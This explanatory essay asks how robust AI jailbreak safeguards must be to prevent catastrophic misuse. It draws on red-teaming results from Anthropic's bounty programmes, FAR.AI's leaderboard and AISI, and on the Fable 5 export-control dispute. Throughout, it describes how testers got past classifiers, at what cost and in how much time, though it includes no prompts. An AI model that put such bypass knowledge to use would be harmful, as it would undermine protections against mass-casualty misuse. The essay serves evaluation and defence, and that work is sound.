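# What Level of Jailbreak Robustness Would Matter for Preventing Catastrophic Misuse

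## What jailbreaks, safeguards and uplift are

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help its developer wants it to withhold. Most jailbreaks, such as those that get a chatbot to swear or write a scene it would normally decline, do little damage. A few could be far more serious, because the most capable models may provide enough information about biology, chemistry and computer security to substantially help someone who wants to kill thousands of people. Developers therefore build safeguards for these models and pay people to try to get past them.

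Attackers still have some success against safeguards. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a public challenge in which participants had to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons that a protective filter should have blocked. Of the participants, 339 got past the filter on the first question and four did so on all eight.

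The filter failed 339 times or four times, depending on what counts as a failure. One could argue for an even lower number, since the answers people extracted were usually less informative than those a model gives with no filter. These counts would lead to quite different decisions about releasing the model. If determined testers keep finding some bypass, as they have so far, somebody has to work out which bypasses would help an attacker cause mass harm and how hard those need to be to find.

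### The basic terms

Suppose a bakery puts a chatbot on its website and lets it talk about anything except the recipe for the bakery's prize-winning cake.

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a deployed model from helping with misuse. The bakery might train the chatbot to decline questions about the cake, filter its answers, and close the accounts of customers who keep asking. A jailbreak is wording that gets the chatbot to reveal the recipe despite the safeguards. A bespoke jailbreak works for one request or a few. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most or all of the forbidden requests, though developers use different thresholds for "universal".

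Whether a leak matters depends on the threat model, a stated account of who the attacker is, what route they take, and what resources and help they have. Suppose the bakery is worried about a rival with an ordinary kitchen, no pastry training and three weeks until a competition. That rival needs the ingredients, the quantities and the method, and probably someone to ask when an attempt fails. A customer who tricks the chatbot into naming the oven temperature has jailbroken it, but that detail brings the rival barely any closer to making the cake.

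Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than with the tools otherwise available. For the rival, it is the difference between the cake he bakes with the chatbot's help and the one he bakes with cookbooks and a search engine. If an old magazine printed the recipe, even a perfect jailbreak gives him almost no uplift.

The bakery could test its safeguards by hiring a red team, people whose job is to try to bypass them. It could also keep a helpful-only model, a version of the chatbot that has no safeguards and answers every request, to see how much there is to leak. AI developers do the same with higher stakes. Anthropic had two groups of novices plan how to acquire an infectious virus, one using only internet search and the other given a helpful-only model. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans, and the group with the model scored significantly higher. The difference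 between the groups' scores is a measure of uplift, though a rough one because each group had only eight people.

Measuring uplift requires choosing which tools count as "otherwise available." Anthropic counted harm relative to a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A fixed date keeps the baseline from shifting as new models are released. If each developer instead compared its model with its competitors' current models, each could truthfully report that its own added very little, even if together they added a lot. OpenAI may still relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI admits this publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully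 rise, and stays more protective than the other company.

### The layers of a deployment

In 2026, developers typically release frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, with several safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate automated systems, screen requests and answers and block harmful ones in real time. Developers can also send a suspicious request to a weaker model, so that the user still gets an answer but from a model less able to help with something dangerous.

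Other safeguards work after the model has answered. In offline monitoring, slower and stronger classifiers check past traffic. On its policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) describes a plan for a small, cheap model to skim this traffic and pass anything suspicious to a larger one. Account bans remove users caught by monitoring, and OpenAI lists identity checks among the ways to stop them from returning under another name. Patching means retraining classifiers to recognise a new jailbreak once a bounty hunter or a monitor has found it, which Anthropic expected to take between one and ten days in many cases. Under vetted access, organisations with a legitimate need for the blocked material can apply for a less restricted version of the model, and the developer checks who they are before granting it.

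Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), when one layer fails, others can still prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. So someone whose jailbreak gets past the classifiers once still has to avoid notice, keep their account, and finish before anyone patches the vulnerability.

Stronger safeguards can block more legitimate requests and use more compute, so "as robust as possible" is not a suitable target. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of reported jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but wrongful blocks on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Anthropic used smaller classifiers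 in production than in its public challenge and aimed for fewer wrongful blocks, which it acknowledged might reduce robustness.

### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Developers set the threshold differently. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for the worst risks, uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic declines to tie the word to any statutory threshold. For novel biological and chemical weapons, its benchmark is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues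 at Google DeepMind (2025), describes the harm more vaguely, as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity".

An attack that killed five thousand people would easily meet OpenAI's threshold but might not meet Anthropic's general definition. In practice the gap is narrower, because both companies worry about biological and chemical weapons in the hands of people with only basic technical training. OpenAI also tracks a capability only if the harm is immediate or irreparable and nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost without frontier AI. Everyday misuse such as phishing or harassment falls outside all of these definitions, so a jailbreak that only helps with such misuse can be a real problem without being catastrophic.

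### What developers' standards ask for

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required Anthropic to make such models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" those abilities. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic interpreted this as a duty to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help somebody build and use such a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in those paths. It rejected two stricter readings, which would have required it to guard against every path, however unlikely, or to stop every attempt on the likely ones. It did so partly because the policy already provided for monitoring and quick repairs, which would make little sense if no attempt ever succeeded.

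Anthropic also wrote that it had set no number because nobody has solid real-world statistics from which to calculate the risk, which made a precise target "difficult to identify". It wanted to change the situation in which it had first made the promise, when almost anyone could obtain and use a universal jailbreak. The closest the report comes to a figure is a forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often.

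Whether that is good enough depends on the threat model. Anthropic assumed an attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and a jailbreak that works one day in ten is unreliable for that purpose. Someone who needed only one afternoon of answers could wait for a day when it worked. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was lower against threats for which a small amount of guidance is enough.

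Anthropic has since dropped the promise in that form. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy tied levels of capability to required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place. In version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that a developer who stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. The wording about jailbreaks is now among the recommendations. In version 3.4, effective July 2026, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using the developers' products or stealing their models. It says this will likely require restrictions, or quick detection of misuse, that are "difficult to reliably, sustainably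 circumvent via jailbreaking".

The old wording described a persistent attacker, while the two adverbs in the new wording require the bypass itself to be persistent. A jailbreak that works on Tuesday and fails on Thursday, or that gets three questions out of ten answered, would not by itself breach the standard. Anthropic already read the old phrase in roughly this way, so the bigger change is that the standard is now a recommendation, which Anthropic expects to meet but will not commit to unilaterally. Its own plan is to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it had adopted by May 2025. That minimum is based on an old product rather than a level of risk, so if attackers improve while the filters stay the same, Anthropic's protection could weaken even though it is following its plan.

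OpenAI's standard is worded more loosely. Before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, one that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. The company can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access are trustworthy, and it can combine these arguments. It proposes sensible, measurable evidence, such as how much a red team achieves with given resources or how long a known jailbreak works before it is patched. OpenAI also commits to setting an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't include any of these thresholds.

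AI Lab Watch's *Openai rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It expresses fairly little concern about biological, chemical and cyber misuse of models that a company runs on its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse and the company could then withdraw the model. That reasoning is sound for harms that build up gradually but less reassuring for a harm that arrives all at once, and OpenAI's criteria focus on harms that are immediate or impossible to undo.

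The framework is also changing. Version 2, from April 2025, has no finished safeguard standard for "Critical" models, the level above High, and OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified one. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, in *Path to Astra*, because of the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. By then, as Constantin reported, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

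OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Such an argument has to connect test results to risk, and there is no settled way to do that. Shah and colleagues wrote that red-teaming can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raises the same problem, asking what to measure and where to set the threshold for a given level of risk.

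Anthropic's new wording covers two of the factors that determine how much a jailbreak matters. "Reliably" refers to breadth, meaning how many of an attacker's questions one technique can get answered, and "sustainably" refers to how long the technique works before a patch or a ban ends it. The quality of the answers also matters, because a bypass that returns vague or wrong instructions may be little more useful than a search engine. The number and skill of the attackers matter too, since a safeguard that stops nearly everyone will still let somebody through if enough people try. The model's capability limits all of this, because even a perfect jailbreak of a weak model produces nothing useful. How much of each an attacker needs depends on the type of harm, because months of laboratory work require ongoing advice, while a fraudster may need only one good answer.

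## Universal and bespoke jailbreaks

A jailbreak counts as universal if it gets a model to answer enough of the forbidden questions in a domain, and to answer them well enough. Researchers set both thresholds differently, so from the same results one team can report a universal jailbreak and another can report none.

### Where researchers draw the line

Joshua Clymer and colleagues give the strictest definition in their 2025 example safety case for misuse safeguards. Their universal jailbreak gives the user the same answer to any question as unrestricted access would. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's first study of its filters, sets a slightly lower bar, requiring the technique to work reliably on the "vast majority" of questions in a domain and draw out highly detailed, specific answers. Anthropic's actual test is stricter than this definition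 about breadth but looser about detail. Testers must get answers to every question on a short list (ten in the first study, eight in later ones), but each answer needs only half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, sets a lower threshold for breadth. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares the safeguards on leading models, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in a domain. An answer counts as a success if automated graders find it compliant and relevant, and if it contains at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, gives no percentage. It describes universal jailbreaks as those that can succeed across many prohibited requests without being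 redesigned for each one.

Suppose a jailbreak gets seven of eight questions answered, each with 60% of the detail a helpful-only model would give. It isn't universal under Clymer's definition, because one question goes unanswered and the other seven answers are incomplete. It also fails Anthropic's test, but only because of the unanswered question, since 60% is enough detail. It would probably pass FAR.AI's test, because 87.5% of the questions are answered and the answers are more than half complete. This is uncertain because FAR.AI builds its checklists from a different model's answers, so the two percentages for detail don't measure quite the same thing. The jailbreak easily fits OpenAI's wording.

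The same problem affects real test results. Anthropic's researchers also count "high-risk vulnerabilities", techniques that get answers to more than five of the eight questions at half detail. Six out of eight is 75%, so a high-risk vulnerability is roughly what FAR.AI calls a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of Anthropic's filters on which paid testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities and no universal jailbreaks. By FAR.AI's threshold, they would have found about five universal jailbreaks.

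### Why breadth matters

The case for worrying mainly about universal jailbreaks is that an attacker would have many questions to ask. Anthropic expects dozens, and Sharma and colleagues argue that a model has to help with nearly all of them before it can bring a novice close to an expert's level. The answers also have to be more specific than general knowledge, and they have to be reliable, because a novice usually can't tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. A universal jailbreak, as Anthropic defines it, gets a model to meet all of these requirements.

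A universal jailbreak saves time for an attacker with many questions. Suppose a bespoke bypass for one question takes five hours to find and a universal jailbreak takes 50. Bespoke bypasses would take 15 hours for three questions and 200 hours for 40, so the universal jailbreak is faster for more than ten questions. In practice, somebody who has found one bypass probably finds the next one faster, which favours the bespoke route, but every extra attempt gives the developer another chance to notice and close the account.

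OpenAI makes this argument about hacking. It says that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and that if each turn needed its own jailbreak, the model would perform worse and the attacker's cost would rise "exponentially". OpenAI doesn't explain why the increase would be exponential. If each turn costs about the same to jailbreak, the total cost rises in proportion to the number of turns, though over hundreds of turns that is still a serious obstacle. For biology, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. It reasonably calls this a hypothesis, since the card includes no measurement of how often such an attacker would need to return for help.

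People can also share a universal jailbreak. Without sharing, an attacker has to be good at both tricking AI models and building weapons, which are quite different skills. With sharing, a hobbyist who has no interest in weapons can post a technique online, and someone who could never have found it can copy it in a few minutes, though the hobbyist may have taken fifty hours to find it. A safeguard that stops 99 people out of 100 may therefore not help much if the hundredth tells the others how to get through. A bespoke jailbreak is less useful to share, because the next person probably has a different question.

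Sharing a jailbreak has a drawback for attackers, however, because developers read the same forums. Timm and colleagues collected many of their techniques from public sources, but they mostly kept the underlying mechanism and rewrote the prompts, since they expected developers to have patched the exact versions in wide circulation. Publishing a jailbreak may therefore make a particular wording useless fairly quickly, while people with some skill can still rework the idea. A small group that keeps its jailbreak private can probably use it for longer, but fewer people benefit.

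The distinction between universal and bespoke jailbreaks blurs once attackers automate their work. Sharma and colleagues are right to include automated approaches in their definition, because a program that writes a new bypass for each question in a minute is effectively universal. So is a folder of eight bespoke bypasses if they cover the eight things a particular plan requires. The next answer's difficulty matters to the attacker, and a single reusable prompt is just one way to reduce it.

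An obvious objection is that some attackers need only one answer, so they don't need a universal jailbreak. If the bakery's rival were a trained pastry chef who had worked out the entire recipe except for how to stop the middle from sinking, one good answer would win him the competition. A scientist stuck on the single hard step of a weapon project would be in the same position, and OpenAI lists help for experts, as well as help for novices, among the biological dangers it plans for.

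The objection is much weaker for novices. A novice would have to know which step was the hard one, recognise the right answer, and then complete all the other steps without help. Universality is therefore a reasonable thing to test for when the threat model is about novices, but a poor one when it is about experts who need little help.

It also suggests a weakness in the tests. Both Anthropic and FAR.AI count questions equally, although some answers are far more useful to an attacker than others. The invented bypass answers seven questions out of eight. If the eighth answer is in any textbook, the attacker can look it up, and the bypass is as good as a universal one. But if the eighth question is about the hard step, the other seven answers may be nearly useless. In both cases, Anthropic's test would not count the bypass as universal, and FAR.AI's probably would.

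### Tests of Anthropic's filters

For the first study, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay hackers for reporting flaws. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,700 hours; their headline figure of "over 3,000" is the bottom of the uncertainty range. Nobody got all ten questions answered with half the detail an unprotected model gives, and nobody got more than six answered when the graders required about the same detail.

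One tester did seem to have succeeded, but the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers. A bug had let the system send up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after each flag. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a universal jailbreak because the classifier itself hadn't failed. That makes sense in a study of classifiers, but it should arguably count when estimating risk, because an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system was broken. The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions, so the result is better evidence of what such filters can achieve than of what a company would want to sell.

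The public challenge in 2025 went less well for the defence. The four people who got through all eight questions took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Most people wouldn't spend that long on casual misuse, but it would add about a week for someone already planning months of laboratory work. Finishing the challenge doesn't prove that a person had a universal jailbreak, because they could have used a different trick for each question.

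Cunningham and colleagues then tested several generations of the filters, again with paid testers and eight questions. On the older design, which checked questions and answers separately, testers sent 695,000 queries and found thirteen high-risk vulnerabilities. Four of those were universal and took an average of 27 hours to discover. On a newer design, which checks each answer together with its question, testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and the one that was universal took 100 hours. The new design is probably better, since testers found vulnerabilities at about half the rate per query, but with only two finds the true improvement could be quite a bit larger or smaller. A single universal jailbreak is also weak evidence of how long the next would take.

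The new classifier was expensive to run, so Cunningham and colleagues built a cheaper two-stage version. Testing of that version found five high-risk vulnerabilities but no universal jailbreak. More than 1,700 hours of testing on the final system, which was meant for everyday use, also found no universal jailbreak.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Anthropic's studies mostly compare its filters with its own earlier ones. Timm and colleagues instead ran the same attacks on models from four companies, so their results show how much the choice of model matters to an attacker.

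The study combined 67 jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The requests covered five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. Each attack first had to succeed on half of a small sample of requests in a domain, then on half of a larger sample. Only attacks that passed both stages were tested on the full set of 72. The main results are from July 2026.

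| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

An attack in the table counts as universal if it reached 75% in at least one of the five domains. For Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's did so. A bit of experience evidently helps a great deal against a weak safeguard, but it made no difference to the number of universal attacks against the two strong ones.

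The dollar figures are better for ranking the models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. They include the cost of using the models but assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They also depend heavily on the method of calculation. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24. In the full report, Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost of finding a jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably. With an adjustment for near-duplicates, this cost is $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the cheap first round of screening. Timm and colleagues found the same ranking of the models under all the settings they tried.

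The full report contradicts the announcement's further claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. Neither the random search nor the expert found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and the random search found none for any of the four models. This exception is important because biological weapons are among the main reasons for having these safeguards. However, the automated graders missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks that human reviewers identified in a validation sample, so some universal ones may have gone uncounted. The graders also didn't check whether any of the answers were correct.

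Still, the gap between the models is large enough that most of these problems would not eliminate it. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. A company that makes its own model very hard to jailbreak may therefore mainly divert attackers to a competitor's model, if that model is capable enough to help them.

### The AI Security Institute's results

AISI has had more success against OpenAI's models than FAR.AI has. OpenAI reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't confirm that the final version worked, because the copy it received had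 a configuration problem.

AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. According to OpenAI, the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model about as capable as before on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expects that more testing would find similar ones.

Unlike a criminal, AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. So "within hours" is how long it takes an expert with inside information. An outsider would presumably need longer, but nobody has published how much longer.

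Developers have made jailbreaking harder over time, at least in some areas. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed for certain kinds of request to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

### Why a failed search gives only a lower bound

FAR.AI also ran its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, although AISI's experts had earlier found one in six hours. The results may differ partly because OpenAI had changed the safeguards in the meantime. The two groups also used very different search methods, which limited the kinds of jailbreak each could find.

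The $14,200 minimum rests on a standard statistical rule. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of that type would succeed. An attacker drawing more attacks from the same pool should therefore expect to try at least about 330 before one works. Timm and colleagues multiply that number by the cost of testing each attack. The calculation is sound for an attacker who keeps drawing combinations at random from FAR.AI's collection, but it gives no minimum for an attacker who does something else.

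FAR.AI's most important omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on the model's last response. Timm and colleagues excluded these because they cost too much to run thousands of times, and acknowledge that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test. That choice is reasonable because FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum. But the two models with no universal jailbreaks in the table passed an easy test, so it would be a mistake to read "over $14,200" as the price of breaking them.

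Anthropic's paid bounty testers found no universal jailbreak for its cheaper two-stage filters, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same kind of programme then found no universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,700 hours. This is decent evidence that typical bounty hunters would struggle to find one, but weaker evidence that experts would, because experts had already succeeded once where bounty hunters failed.

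Searching much more extensively for universal jailbreaks helps, but it doesn't find them all. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a set of hacking exercises, and on none after OpenAI's fixes. People at AISI still found others. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

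A successful search, by contrast, sets an upper limit on the effort someone with the same skills and access would need. The evidence on GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards consists of a random search that failed and an expert search, with inside information, that succeeded in hours. Most real attackers fall between the two, a range so wide that it is hard to say whether a competent criminal group would need days or months.

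OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a substantial improvement, but an average over many attempts can't show whether a universal jailbreak remains. The model would refuse about 92% of requests if every technique worked on one request in twelve, but also if one technique in twelve worked on every request and the others never worked.

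## Judging a single jailbreak: the Fable 5 dispute and severity scales

In June 2026, the US government had to decide how serious one jailbreak was, with no agreed way to do so. Its decision led Anthropic to withdraw a model from all its users for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic let only a small group of trusted organisations use it to defend software against attack. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers blocked most requests that looked like hacking, and in Anthropic's apps the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Those classifiers mattered a lot because Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

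Within days, US officials learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to break into a system. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including any it employed, access to either model. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the order unprecedented, partly because the department had previously held that using software remotely doesn't count as exporting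 it. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

On June 26, the department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but the government could vet the organisations using it, which it couldn't do for the general public.

### What each side said

The government said little in public about its evidence. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes the administration as attributing the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the partner as Amazon and reported the government's view that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo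 (2026), four members of Congress asked the department for its technical evaluations and asked whether other public models had the same capability. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls on Fable 5, he said only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it.

Anthropic disputed the jailbreak's severity on the day of the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it said it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, an attacker who got these results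 from Fable 5 was no better off than one using an older model.

That is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what their technique could obtain. If a burglar used a copied key to open a garden shed that anyone could have forced with a screwdriver, the owner would still want to know whether the key opens the house. The equivalent test for Fable 5 would be to try the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test like this.

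The government had some reason to be cautious. The model had been public for three days, the report came from a credible source, and by CNAS's account Anthropic had not immediately fixed the jailbreak and disabled access. But checking whether other models could do the same thing is quick, and Anthropic had done some of this by the evening of the order. The department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later examined Fable 5's original and updated safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The order therefore looks disproportionate, although most of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic.

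AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous, and uses the Fable 5 shutdown as its example. The general point is right, since one good answer can sometimes be enough to help someone cause serious harm. But the shutdown doesn't demonstrate this, because it shows only that officials were alarmed.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the fix inconveniences users even if the jailbreak was never dangerous.

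### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence relies on a distinction between what its classifiers block and what it considers dangerous. The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, because a filter that blocked only clearly harmful requests would miss some harmful ones. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

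Suppose the bakery from earlier protects its cake recipe by stopping its chatbot from discussing baking at all. A customer who tricks the chatbot into explaining how to grease a tin has got past the filter but only reached the safety margin. If he learns exactly how much butter is in the cake, he has what Anthropic calls a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one thing the bakery wanted to protect. Anthropic rates these as low to moderate in severity. With a universal jailbreak, he could get the whole recipe and all the bakery's other secrets.

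Anthropic placed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 in the mildest group, which covers the safety margin and sometimes ambiguous requests just beyond it. This is plausible for finding simple vulnerabilities, which defenders do every day. It is less clearly right for the exploit code, because Anthropic's list of cyber requests, published in July, includes writing exploits among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. Anthropic can reply that every model it tried could write that exploit, but this would make the jailbreak mild because its output was easy to get elsewhere, not because the request was harmless.

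A large safety margin also makes simple counts of jailbreaks misleading. A cautious developer blocks more harmless requests, so there are more ways to get past its filter without learning anything dangerous. If a competitor's model answers the same requests freely, nobody will report those answers as jailbreaks.

Conversely, a model may be easy to jailbreak on topics its developer protects only lightly. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful topics. A screenshot of the model being offensive is therefore probably weak evidence about its biology safeguards.

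### What testers found before the release

Anthropic's June 12 statement also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. AISI had made considerable progress towards one, though, and Fable 5's system card includes its interim findings (Anthropic, 2026). Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, in which the model uses tools over many steps, and it sometimes let them complete several malicious steps in a row.

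CNAS summarises this as a jailbreak found within hours and extended to agentic work within days. That is accurate but leaves out an important limit. AISI couldn't reliably get the model to complete long tasks from start to finish. AISI also warned that the times don't measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, because the testing period was short and AISI had to adapt its methods to a new setting. It was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

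Whether these results are compatible with Anthropic's statement depends on what "universal" means. The system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and its test tasks included building ransomware and taking over a target system. AISI had no jailbreak that worked reliably on complete tasks of that length, so the statement was correct by this definition. AISI's jailbreak might still have met FAR.AI's threshold of 75% of individual requests within hours, but AISI didn't report what share of its questions the model answered.

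Other testers had less success than AISI. Most of them worked on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. A public bounty programme received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. They couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, but a serious attacker might be able to do both. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, found a way to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt it to the safeguards Anthropic was about to launch, and found no universal jailbreak.

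Anthropic said in the system card that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They held up for complete tasks during AISI's short test, but lasted only a few hours for single questions.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

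Capability gain is another name for uplift. Its top score, 4, is for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong, because the attacker then needs enough expertise to pick out the correct ones. Breadth is how many targets or types of attack the technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

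Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A published jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The factors multiply, since a jailbreak that reaches twice as many attackers and helps each of them twice as much is roughly four times as bad. Adding the scores captures this if each point stands for a multiple, as on an earthquake scale, because adding points then amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities.

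If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however broad or easy to find the jailbreak is. Without that rule, a famous jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still receive a high total score. Anthropic measures the gain against the tools available at the time, so finding Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021, would have counted as serious that year but would score zero today.

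Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one but may not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer can't fix the problem soon. The ban on lowering it is sensible because a developer scoring its own model has an incentive to understate the severity. The developer could still do so, however, by giving a low score for capability gain at the start.

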